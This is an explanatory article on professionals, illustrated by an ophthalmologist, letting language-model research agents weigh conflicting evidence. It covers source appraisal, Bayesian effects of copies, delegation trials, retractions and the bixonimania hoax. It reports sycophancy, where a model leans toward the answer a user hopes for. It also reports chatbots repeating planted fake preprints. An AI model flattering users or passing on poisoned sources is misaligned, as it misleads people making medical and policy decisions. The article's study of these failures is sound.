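# Relying on language models to weigh evidence for professional decisions

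## What it means to let a model weigh the evidence

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what should come next, based on patterns in a large body of earlier writing. Most commercial models can also search the web and read the pages they find. Doctors, lawyers, financial analysts, consultants and civil servants now use them to read everything on a question and draw an overall conclusion, which once took a junior colleague days. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research*, which announced the company's research tool in February 2025, described a system that would "find, analyze, and synthesize hundreds of online sources" and write a report as good as a research analyst's. Synthesis means combining several sources into one answer, estimate or recommendation. It can go wrong even when every source is real and every summary is accurate, because some sources may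 deserve more belief than others.

Suppose an ophthalmologist screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease of the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause loss of sight. Annual screening is well supported in general, but Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast information and slow evidence in the large language models era* that the evidence is weaker for patients with early, stable disease who take newer drugs. The ophthalmologist has a group of such patients and wants to know whether she can safely examine them every two years instead. She asks a model with web search, which finds ten sources. Six favour the longer interval: a conference abstract; a press release, a news story and a blog post about that abstract; and two small single-clinic studies. The other four are larger studies that followed patients for years, and they point against it. The answer to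 her question depends on what the ten sources show together.

### From the question to the answer

A systematic review is the most formal way to answer her. Reviewers find the sources, appraise each one (judge how far to trust it before combining it with the others), weigh them together and report the result. They fix the method in advance and record all four steps. A research agent, meaning a language model that runs searches on its own until it has enough to write a report, can produce a similar-looking report in under half an hour.

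Finding sources is the step that agents most plainly carry out. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) models an agent as a loop in which it can query a search engine, fetch the full text of a page, or stop. Each query returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short snippets. Larger systems run several loops at once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that draws up a plan, assigns parts of the question to subagents that search in parallel, and writes the answer from what they send back.

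The sources a model weighs depend heavily on the search engine's ranking, and a high rank doesn't mean a source is good. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions of the system consistently chose content farms (sites that churn out pages designed to rank well) over lower-ranked academic papers and other authoritative sources. The engineers added advice about source quality to the prompts, which they say helped. Agents can also read too little. Yu and colleagues studied the logs of an agent running on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 100 hard web-search questions. In 20 of them it relied on search snippets without opening the pages, and in 20 it stopped before it had enough evidence. A snippet is only a sentence or two long and seldom explains how the researchers did the study.

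That loop has no separate step for appraising sources. Yu and colleagues express the final report as a function of the question and the pool of documents, so any judging of the documents has to happen inside that function. It may well happen. Anthropic's subagents, for example, write out reasoning after each search, partly to evaluate the quality of the results. But the loop has no step that requires a verdict on every source or carries those verdicts forward to the stage where they would matter. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, lists five steps: the user describes the outcome, chooses websites or files if necessary, reviews a research plan, follows progress and receives a report with links. Assessing the sources is not one of the steps, and the links are there so that the user can verify the information. When the tool first came out, OpenAI conceded that it struggled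 to separate "authoritative information from rumors", as Futurism reported. The tool's models have changed since then, so the admission is weak evidence about today's version.

Designers can add a step for appraising evidence. *VeriTrace* (2026), a design for research agents, scores source quality and records where sources disagree. Its developers accept that early search results can still bias the report, and they want people to check the output before anyone uses it in medicine, law or finance.

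A score helps only if it is right, and the test results so far are discouraging. Wu and colleagues, summarising other people's experiments, report that models extracted specified facts from a supplied text with over 98% accuracy. But when models judged risk of bias, the chance that a study's design has distorted its result, they agreed with expert reviewers from Cochrane, an organisation best known for medical systematic reviews, only 57 to 70% of the time. Newer models may do better, but copying a number out of a paper and deciding whether to believe it are evidently different skills. Wu and colleagues also warn that models can reproduce the language of appraisal without the reasoning, so a reader cannot tell from the phrase "high-quality evidence" whether any reasoning supports it.

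Weighing is even harder to observe. A meta-analysis, which combines studies statistically, gives each study a numerical weight that critics can dispute. A language model doesn't state such weights unless a user asks for them, and even then they may not match what influenced the answer. When subagents do the searching, the lead agent works from their summaries. If a summary omits that a study had only forty patients, the lead agent can't give the study less weight for its small size.

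Yu and colleagues tried to count failures of this kind. They ran two research agents on 100 report-writing tasks each and had GPT-5 grade the logs. It marked down one agent in 10 cases and the other in 23 for overlooking contradictions or relying too much on sources that came up early or prominently. I would not put much weight on the exact figures, because a language model did the grading, using categories that people had drawn up from a sample of logs.

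The counts also don't measure whether the evidence is sound. Yu and colleagues define a good report by its grounding in the collected documents, its consistency across sources and its completeness. A report that faithfully repeats an unsound document can do well on all three if nothing else in the pool contradicts that document.

Reporting is the last step, and part of it happens after the report is written. Anthropic's system finishes its research, then passes the report and the documents to a separate citation agent, which works out where the references should go. Readers can use the links to find a claim in the sources, but not to tell how much weight it was given. A sentence with four links looks equally well supported whether they lead to four studies or to one study and three pages about it.

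### The model as an epistemic proxy

If the ophthalmologist acts on the model's answer, she is using it as an epistemic proxy, meaning a person or system whose judgement of the evidence a decision-maker uses in place of their own. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) applies the term to language models that synthesise evidence to inform decisions. She already uses guideline panels as proxies, and she will never read most of the papers behind their advice. But a panel normally publishes its methods, grades its evidence and has its members put their names to the result, whereas with a model she mostly has just the answer and the links.

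Handing over an inquiry means handing over several tasks. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) takes a list of them from the philosopher de Ridder: posing a good question, choosing a way to pursue it, recognising an answer, assessing the quality of the evidence, and judging whether one has considered the relevant lines of investigation. The ophthalmologist still poses the question, and she might hope to keep some control over evidence quality by adding "cite reputable sources" to her request. Clark and colleagues found that users share such instructions in online communities mostly without measuring whether they work. They also examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies and products and found no tool that let users confirm the system had followed the instruction.

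Search engines ranked documents and left users to judge their credibility, whereas a language model gives one fluent answer that no longer shows how the sources differed. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) think this is the important change. They also make the much stronger claim that language models cannot judge evidence at all, because a model only continues text and nothing in that process separates a true continuation from a false one.

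The stronger claim fits poorly with Pradhan and Goley's findings. Their models could identify many planted flaws when asked to review the statistics in a single claim, but gave impossible statistics nearly as much influence as valid ones when the claim appeared among other sources. The models seem to have had the ability to detect the flaws but not used it. The narrower point holds whichever view of models is right. A doctor who reads only the finished paragraph never sees the ten sources, and so has little opportunity to question any of them.

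People often confuse this problem with invented references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) classed as fabricated 10.7% of the web addresses from two deep research agents and 4.8% of those from eight models with ordinary search. The rate was 13.3% for Google's agent and 3.5% for OpenAI's. A program that tries every link can catch many of these, but it would find nothing wrong with the ophthalmologist's ten sources, all of which exist. Checking that each source supports the sentence citing it would not help either, if the model has summarised them correctly. Unverified evidence is the wider category, covering any source or claim that nobody involved has checked for existence, accuracy or soundness. In the ophthalmologist's case, the missing check is for soundness.

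Sycophancy, a model's tendency to defer to its user, is another separate fault. If the ophthalmologist mentions that she is hoping for a two-year interval, a sycophantic model will lean toward that answer, and she can reduce the risk by not mentioning it. Withholding her preference doesn't stop a bad study from swaying the model, because that influence comes from the document. Pradhan and Goley also distinguish sycophancy, which depends on what the user prefers, from the failure they describe, which depends on whether a source looks like credible analysis. Technical wording, precise numbers and a known name can all make a source look credible. These are surface cues, features of how a source looks or sounds that are not themselves proof of quality.

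### How professions grade evidence

Most professions that base decisions on documents have written rules for judging them. Medicine has some of the most elaborate. Wu and colleagues describe a progression from data to information to evidence to practice, and argue that information becomes evidence only through appraisal. Reviewers start with individual studies, using a risk-of-bias tool to assess how each was conducted. For a randomised trial, they check whether treatments were assigned purely by chance, how many patients dropped out, and whether the people measuring the outcome knew who was in which group.

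Reviewers then use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation) to rate the whole body of evidence on a question. They can lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias, and they end with one of four levels of certainty, from high to very low. Indirectness would matter in the ophthalmologist's case, since a sound study of patients on older drugs addresses a slightly different question from hers. Publication bias arises when positive results are published more often than negative ones, and reading the ten sources, however carefully, will not reveal the unpublished studies.

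Lawyers, by contrast, rank sources by their legal authority. In common-law systems, a higher court's decision binds the courts below it, a decision from another jurisdiction is at most persuasive, and a later ruling can leave a case with no authority. Even a poorly argued binding decision outranks a brilliant article. So a model that ranked sources by the strength of their reasoning would mislead a lawyer, even if it judged the reasoning very well.

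Auditors look at where a document came from and how it reached them. Under International Standard on Auditing 500, they generally trust evidence from independent outside sources more than a company's own records, evidence they obtained directly more than secondhand evidence, and originals more than copies.

Intelligence analysts in NATO countries have long used the Admiralty system, in which they grade the reliability of a source from A to F and the credibility of each report from 1 to 6. The grades are separate because a report can be true or false however reliable its source is. Pradhan and Goley take a similar distinction from psychology, between vigilance about who is speaking and vigilance about whether the content is coherent. A report gets the best credibility grade when other independent sources confirm it, so the analyst has to check that those sources are in fact independent.

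### What quality and copying do to the total

A Bayes factor puts a number on how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion. It is how many times likelier the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To use it, write the probability of the claim as odds (50% is odds of 1 to 1) and multiply:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

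Suppose a sound study reports a positive result with probability 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. A positive result then has a Bayes factor of 0.5/0.05, or 10. An unsound study, whose method is so poor that its result doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, reports a positive result with probability 0.5 either way. That result has a Bayes factor of 1, so a reader should ignore it.

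Now suppose the reader cannot tell whether a study is sound and gives it an even chance. If the claim is true, the probability of a positive report is 0.5 in either case. If the claim is false, the probability is half of 0.05 plus half of 0.5, or 0.275. The Bayes factor is 0.5/0.275, or about 1.8. This is well below 5.5, the average of the Bayes factors for a sound study (10) and an unsound one (1), because unsound studies produce ten out of every eleven positive reports when the claim is false.

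With two positive reports and even odds at the start, the totals come out as follows.

| The two reports | Combined Bayes factor | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Independent studies, both at face value | 100 | 99% |
| Independent studies, each with an even chance of being sound | 3.3 | 77% |
| Separate studies with one shared method, which has an even chance of being sound | 2.0 | 66% |
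| Two copies of one study with an even chance of being sound | 1.8 | 65% |

A reader who ignores the quality of the studies is 99% confident when the evidence supports 77%. If the reader allows for quality but mistakes a copy for a second study, they are 77% confident when the evidence supports 65%. A press release adds nothing to the abstract it describes, because it would report the same result whether or not the result was true. A shared method is easier to miss. Two teams may collect their own data but grade the images with the same faulty software. Their studies are then sound or unsound together, so the second adds hardly more than a copy would.

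Checking a study is usually more useful than finding another like it. After one doubtful report, the reader is 65% confident in the claim. Checking the method raises her confidence to 91% if she finds it sound and returns it to 50% if she finds it unsound. Without checking, she would need eight independent doubtful reports to become as confident as two sound ones would make her. Marking every study down by the same amount would leave her at 77% after two studies, which is much too low if both are sound.

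Real studies are seldom either perfect or worthless, and clinicians aren't given the probability that a study is sound. But even rough numbers show how much appraisal can matter in the ophthalmologist's case. A negative report from a sound study also has a Bayes factor: 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. This is not far below 1 because these studies miss a true effect half the time. If all ten sources are taken at face value, as separate sound studies, the six in favour multiply the odds by a million. The four against reduce them to about 77,000 to 1, and the two-year interval looks safe beyond reasonable doubt.

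Now suppose someone appraises the sources and discards the press release, the news story and the blog post as copies. The abstract and the two clinic studies each have an even chance of being sound, and together they multiply the odds by 6. The four larger studies are sound and multiply the odds by 0.077. The odds come to about 0.46 to 1, a probability of 32%, so the ophthalmologist continues to see her patients every year.

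## Deciding whether to delegate the synthesis

Appraising ten sources properly could take the ophthalmologist two or three working days. A model would draft an answer in under an hour, and she has to decide whether the time saved is worth any extra mistakes.

A full systematic review can take six months to well over a year and cost more than $100,000, according to estimates cited by Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026) in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*. Gavrilova and Galli (2026), in *From reviews to real-time*, write that a team of five can need up to 67 weeks. That figure is calendar time, so it doesn't show how many hours of work a model could save. In some areas, more than half of reviews go out of date within five and a half years. Hilkenmeier and colleagues cite an analysis of lung cancer research in which comprehensive,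 up-to-date reviews covered only 10 to 17% of the relevant treatment comparisons.

### Time saved in reviews

Much of the work in a systematic review is screening and data extraction. Reviewers read titles and abstracts to decide which studies to keep, then copy those studies' methods and results into a table. The most striking results for both tasks come from otto-SR, which UBC Wiki, a University of British Columbia site, describes as a company's tool built on OpenAI models. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) compared it with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 citations from five reviews. The tool kept 96.7% of the studies that belonged in the reviews, while the researchers kept 81.7%. Both discarded about 98% of the rest. In data extraction, the tool was right 93.1% of the time and the researchers 79.7%.

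The developers then used otto-SR to update 12 Cochrane reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, though any update would pick up some studies published since. After two people verified the output, the new analyses made the results of two reviews statistically significant and removed significance from a third. According to an abstract with the same title for the research society ISPOR, the update took two days, compared with about 12 work-years by traditional methods.

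That comparison is too generous. In a news report excerpted by the librarian Gary Price, Justin Clark of Bond University objected that the tool "only does two of the big tasks of a review" and didn't design the review, search for studies, assess their risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. The developers have since added risk-of-bias assessment, but the tool still doesn't do most of the tasks he listed. The time saved on a finished update also depends on how long the two verifiers need.

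Screening with a single model can even create work. When Hilkenmeier and colleagues reanalysed earlier studies, they found that fewer than one in three of the records a single model marked as relevant were relevant, and someone has to check the full text of each false one. They propose using three models from different companies and accepting a decision only when all three agree, which happened for about four in five abstracts across six datasets. People first screen 10 to 20% of all the abstracts to see whether the models do well enough to continue, then read any others on which the models disagree, so people would still read roughly a third of the abstracts.

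The best evidence that language models save time even when a person checks their work concerns data extraction. In *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared assisted and manual extraction in six reviews that were already under way. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and the research institute RTI International funded the work. Versions of Anthropic's Claude extracted data from 63 studies and a person verified each extraction, while other reviewers extracted the data manually. Adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced the data found errors in 9.0% of the assisted extractions and 11.0% of the manual ones. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% and 2.7%. The assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers found it hard to track time consistently.

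Savings on a whole review look smaller. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the UK government commissioned from the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Two researchers separately reviewed how the spread of technology affects British growth and productivity, one with AI tools and one without. The assisted review took 90.5 hours and the other 117.75, a saving of 23%, according to PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports but who won* (2025). Most of the saving came in the analysis phase, which took 34 hours without AI. *Using AI in Research Reviews*, an account of such trials by the behavioural research group BR-UK, reports that this phase took 56% less time with AI, a saving of about 19 hours. The assisted first draft read less fluently and needed more revision. Because only one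 researcher did each review, the exercise cannot show how much of the difference was due to the tools.

Avis (2026) tested three kinds of AI tool on 19 evidence products written for development and diplomacy officials. The tools showed promise in the early stages of research but were of limited use for complex, multi-part questions, the kind officials are most likely to want help with.

### Whether professionals decide better

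Faster reading helps only if the decisions don't get worse. The largest field studies of decision quality come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o with a summary of relevant guidelines in its instructions. It checks the notes as the officer writes them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal blocks the next step until the officer has read the warning.

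*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, or one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

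In a later, more rigorous trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an emergency referral or a missed diagnosis. The failure rate was 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice to develop the tool, but had no part in the study.

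The trial could have missed a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, and estimated that detecting modest effects on rare events such as death or hospital admission would take more than 100,000 patients. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records judged the diagnoses and treatment plans better in the group with the tool. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and the model cost four US cents per patient. At that price even a small improvement would be worth having, but the trial did not establish that patients fared better with the tool.

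Experiments on written cases give mixed results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult diagnoses. Physicians with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the physicians averaged 519 seconds per case with the model and 565 without it, which is also not a significant difference.

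Another trial asked 92 physicians how they would manage patients. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes to each case. The largest gain was among beginners. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), 77.5% of the diagnoses that students ranked first were correct when they had a model, compared with 32.4% when they didn't. Beginners have the most to gain because they know the least, which also makes it hard for them to notice when the model is wrong.

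The way a tool presents its advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a radiology experiment in which standard model output improved physicians' accuracy by 5 percentage points (confidence interval −1.8 to 11.8). Other formats produced quite different results, so a hospital can't assume that results from one interface will carry over to another.

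These studies test how well models help with a patient's case, but the ophthalmologist wants a model to weigh conflicting research. She would also read the model's conclusion first, while Penda's officers write down their own view before the tool checks it for faults. The Penda results therefore support using a model as a second reader more directly than using one as an epistemic proxy. Most of the models tested are also much less capable than those on sale in late 2026, so newer ones may do better in both roles.

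### The hurried reader

A fair assessment also compares a model with what professionals would do without it, because few would carry out a careful review. A clinician with 11 minutes for a consultation won't read ten papers. She will rely on memory, a guideline that may be out of date, or the first abstract she finds. If a model's answer is better than that, patients gain from delegation even when the answer falls well short of a Cochrane review.

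*Machine Advisors* (Špecián, 2024) makes a similar case for legislatures. Human experts are scarce, especially in poorer countries, and legislators have to book them in advance for a limited time. Experts tend to stay within their disciplines, so politicians with little relevant training have to combine their advice. They also misremember facts, overstate their certainty and have careers and funders to consider. A model is available at any hour, answers follow-up questions and can write across disciplines. Špecián concedes that models invent facts and carry values of their own, and suggests having several debate each other before the legislators deliberate and vote.

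The argument is strong, but if the clinician has only an hour, it should compare an hour of skimming papers with an hour spent on a model's report, including any checking. In Goh and colleagues' experiment, which came closest to this comparison, every physician had 60 minutes for up to six cases, and access to GPT-4 made little measurable difference. The clinician could also leave current practice alone until someone has time to look at the evidence properly. A polished report with forty links may lead her to act more boldly than if she had skimmed two abstracts and knew how little she had read, even though she understands the evidence no better.

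### Understanding, skill and checking

Quattrociocchi and colleagues object to delegation on principle. They use the word "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that a reader feels she knows something without having judged it. On their account, a model that is usually right makes this worse, because its fluent answers make evaluation seem optional.

Someone deciding whether to rely on a model can count its errors without settling whether it understands anything. Patients rely on doctors whose reasoning they can't follow, and Špecián's list of expert failings shows that human understanding doesn't guarantee good advice. But this approach works only where someone has counted the errors, and the studies of review work mostly counted them in screening and extraction, not in weighing one source against another.

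Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that relying on models does harm even when they are reliable. A belief can be justified because it comes from a source that is usually right, or because the person who holds it understands the reasons for it. Hila thinks a model can supply the first kind of justification but not the second. A professional who accepts reliable answers without working through the reasons has less justification for what she believes and is less able to do her job. If a whole profession does this, fewer people will be able to give the reasons or notice when they are bad.

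Hila holds that people should either understand the reasons for a claim or consistently assess how reliable its source is. Medicine could not function if every doctor had to understand the reasons for everything, but this duty applies within a person's own field of competence, so the objection is narrower than it first appears. An ophthalmologist who asks a model about a heart drug is in much the same position as one who asks a cardiologist. But if she asks it about retinopathy, she is giving up the judgement that other doctors rely on her to make.

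Penda offers a little evidence that skills may not decline in practice. Among officers who used the tool, the share of visits in which its first signal was red fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they learned to avoid the mistakes it flagged. But these officers were still writing their own assessments first. Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills, and the Penda figures don't rule that out for people who start from the model's answer.

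Checking a model's work can use up the time saved by delegating it. This didn't happen with extraction in Gartlehner and colleagues' study, where the 41 minutes saved already accounted for a person verifying the data. That check is quick because the verifier can compare each number with the paper it came from. A conclusion drawn from ten papers can't be checked against a single page. To find out whether the model weighed the papers sensibly, the ophthalmologist has to read and appraise them herself, which is most of the work she meant to delegate. If she checks less, more errors will remain.

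### A break-even rule

The choice comes down to hours saved against errors added. To compare them, express the cost of an error in hours: how many hours of work would it be worth spending to avoid one? Delegation then makes sense when

checking time + (remaining error rate × cost of an error) < manual time + (manual error rate × cost of an error)

Checking time includes writing the request and correcting the answer. The remaining error rate is the proportion of answers that are still wrong afterwards.

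Suppose a professional takes 20 hours to do a synthesis by hand and gets it wrong 2% of the time. If she delegates it to a model, she spends 6 hours checking the result, and it is still wrong 5% of the time. Delegating saves 14 hours but adds 3 percentage points of error, so the two methods break even when an error does as much harm as losing 14/0.03, or about 467, hours. She should delegate if an error would do less harm than that, and otherwise do the work herself. The same calculation can include a hurried reader who skims the model's synthesis for, say, one hour and has a 15% error rate. All these figures are invented. The table gives the expected total for each method in hours.

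| Cost of an error | Skimming (1 hour, 15% wrong) | Model with checking (6 hours, 5% wrong) | By hand (20 hours, 2% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 4 | 7 | 20.4 |
| 100 hours | 16 | 11 | 22 |
| 467 hours | 71 | 29 | 29 |
| 1,000 hours | 151 | 56 | 40 |
| 5,000 hours | 751 | 256 | 120 |

On these figures, delegation is best for questions of medium importance, where an error would lose her between 50 and 467 hours. For less important questions, skimming is good enough. If she has only one hour whichever method she uses, they all take the same time, so she should choose the one with the lowest error rate, whatever the stakes.

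The case for delegating data extraction is sensitive to small differences in error rates. Gartlehner and colleagues found the assisted method both faster and slightly more accurate, which would make it the better choice however long errors took to correct. But the 63 studies yielded 9,341 data items, or about 148 each. If the true rate of major errors were half a percentage point higher with the model, each study would contain about 0.7 more of them, and the 41 minutes saved would be worthwhile only if a major error took less than about 55 minutes to correct. The time saved on the whole job should therefore be compared with the expected number of errors across all items, rather than with the error rate per item.

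The harm an error does depends on what happens next. A lawyer can tolerate more mistakes in an internal memo that a colleague will test than in a brief she is about to file. Reversibility matters because most errors do their damage over time. If a government department bases a pilot scheme on a bad synthesis and loses the equivalent of 50 hours a month, stopping after three months limits the loss to 150 hours, which is well within the range where delegating makes sense. If nobody notices for a year, the loss is 600 hours, and the department should have done the synthesis by hand.

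Some errors go undetected. A patient who loses her sight might have lost it under either screening interval, and a policy may fail for many reasons unrelated to the evidence behind it. An undetected error continues to do harm, and it also keeps the professional from learning her own error rates, which the calculation depends on. The break-even point would rise to 1,400 hours if the model's remaining error rate were 3% instead of 5%, and fall to 175 hours if it were 10%.

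She can't work out from her own experience which error rate is right. Twenty correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate as high as 14%. To distinguish 5% from 2% with the usual statistical safeguards, she would need nearly 600 syntheses done each way, all on questions with known answers. No clinic or law firm will manage that alone, so the figures have to come from shared tests on such questions. Until they exist for her kind of question, she should apply the rule with both a pessimistic and an optimistic error rate, and delegate only if the result favors it in both cases.

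The rule also treats all errors as equally serious, but the ophthalmologist's possible errors differ in severity. Suppose she has 200 patients in the group and each examination takes 20 minutes. If the model wrongly advises her to keep seeing them every year, she carries out 100 unnecessary examinations a year. These take about 33 hours of her time and some of her patients' time, but she can switch to a longer interval whenever better evidence appears. If the model wrongly advises a two-year interval, she saves those hours but a patient may go blind. So she might have the model weigh the evidence first and accept its answer if it supports her current practice. If it recommends the longer interval, she should read and appraise the ten sources herself before changing her practice.

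## Controlling which sources the model uses

The ophthalmologist's ten sources were whatever a web search returned. She could instead have had the model search a medical database, or given it the papers herself, which might have changed the answer by changing the evidence the model had to weigh. How much control she has depends on how sources reach the model.

### How a source gets in

A model learns from some sources during training. Only the developer can screen these sources, by collecting and filtering the training text. The finished model contains no list of documents that a user could inspect or edit. Screening ends on a cut-off date, so a model trained on text up to January won't have learned that a journal withdrew a paper in March.

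With live search, the model also reads pages when someone asks a question, and there are more chances to screen them. The search engine ranks the results, the tool's developer can block some sites, and the model picks which pages to open. Some tools let users limit the search to websites they name.

A user who uploads files can appraise each one before the model sees it. But uploading files doesn't remove what the model learned in training, which may disagree with them. Such disagreement is one form of knowledge conflict, a term that also covers disagreement between two sources given to the model. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) cites earlier work in which models favoured documents that matched what they had already learned. So even if the ophthalmologist uploads ten papers and tells the model to use nothing else, its training may still affect which of the ten it follows.

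### The invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students and others how information travels through language models. In early 2024 she and her team made up an illness called bixonimania, which supposedly gave people sore eyes and discoloured eyelids after too much blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that they spread word of it through two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, a site where researchers post studies before peer review.

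The team filled the papers with warnings. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and neither his university nor its city exists. The team credited funding to the Galactic Triad and thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise. At least one paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up." The condition's name alone should have made a doctor suspicious, because "mania" is a psychiatric term.

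In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described the nonexistent condition bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match it. Another tool gave a prevalence of one in 90,000 people, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*. Some of these answers were to direct questions about bixonimania, which encouraged a description, and others were to questions about blue light and discoloured eyelids.

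The false information in the April answers probably came from live search, because the first preprint appeared on 26 April and the second in May, and training and releasing a model takes months. Some of those answers may have drawn only on the blog posts. Osmanovic Thunström was surprised that the preprints carried so much weight, since she regards preprint servers as "academia's sort of tabloids" where anything can end up.

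The case is only anecdotal evidence about models in general, and the published accounts don't give the share of questions that produced a false answer. The test was hard in one way, because nobody else had written about bixonimania. No source contradicted the fake papers, so the chatbots could only repeat them or answer that they had found nothing credible. The test was easy in another way, because anyone who read the papers would have seen the joke, while an ordinary bad study has no such obvious signs.

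People also failed to recognize bixonimania as a joke. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) reported on 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes at a hospital in Haryana, India, in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, published in the peer-reviewed medical journal Cureus. In a passage on screen time, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of periorbital melanosis, linked it to blue light and cited the second preprint. A search could then return a hospital study as well as the preprints, which would make bixonimania seem to have independent support.

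Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026. Its notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), carries the authors' names, although the editor-in-chief made the decision and the authors disagree with it. According to the notice, the paper contained three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and the journal's staff had lost confidence in the accuracy or provenance of the work. The preprint server has removed both original papers.

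The chatbots' answers have changed as well. In March 2026 the search tool Perplexity still described the invented condition as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT called it probably made up or fringe. By April the platforms seemed to recognise the hoax, according to Straight Arrow News. That is encouraging, but the journal Nature had reported the hoax by then, and a model with live search could find the coverage, which is much easier than recognising a bad source that no journalist has exposed.

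### Papers that journals have withdrawn

Retracting a paper does little to change the copies already in circulation. Cureus published its retraction notice as a separate document, sixteen months after the article, so anyone who downloaded the article in the meantime has a file with no warning on it. A model trained on text from those sixteen months could have learned from the article but not the notice. A model with live search can identify the retraction only if it opens the notice or a copy of the article marked as retracted.

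So the check has to happen on the day someone uses the paper. The ophthalmologist can look up each study on the journal's site or in a public list of retractions such as the Retraction Watch database. Lawyers face the same difficulty when a higher court overturns a decision. A legal database may flag the change, but a copy of the judgment saved last year won't show it.

She should also read the reason for a retraction. The Cureus notice describes a problem with three references and doesn't identify an error in the measurements of the 250 patients. Leaving the study out would still be sensible, since the journal no longer vouches for it. But a retraction doesn't by itself change the later papers that relied on the study. If she wants to use a paper that cites it, the reason for the retraction helps her judge whether that paper is affected.

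Some unretracted papers have similar faults. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit that flagged thousands of suspected fabricated references in openly available papers in PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's full-text archive. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Many of the suspect references paired a plausible but nonexistent title with an identifier that led to an unrelated paper. A program that only tests whether links work would pass such references, so a reference checker also needs to compare titles.

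Fabricated references leave any claim that rests on them unsupported, and they suggest that neither the authors nor the reviewers checked the list. They don't prove that the paper's own data are wrong. A model that reads the paper gets the claim with a citation number, which makes the claim look supported.

### Judging a site by its reputation

Nobody can appraise the whole web by hand, but a model could sort reliable sites from unreliable ones. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, tested how well six models do this for news. They gave each model the homepage text of 2,286 English-language outlets, asked whether each outlet was reliable, and compared the answers with those of NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists to rate news sites.

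The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the unreliable sites but did worse on the reliable ones. Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, wrongly rejected 35% of the reliable sites, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rejected 32%. The models also rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable outlets in the centre or on the left. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in training text, so the models also reject legitimate journalism that shares some of that vocabulary. They don't attribute the pattern to partisanship.

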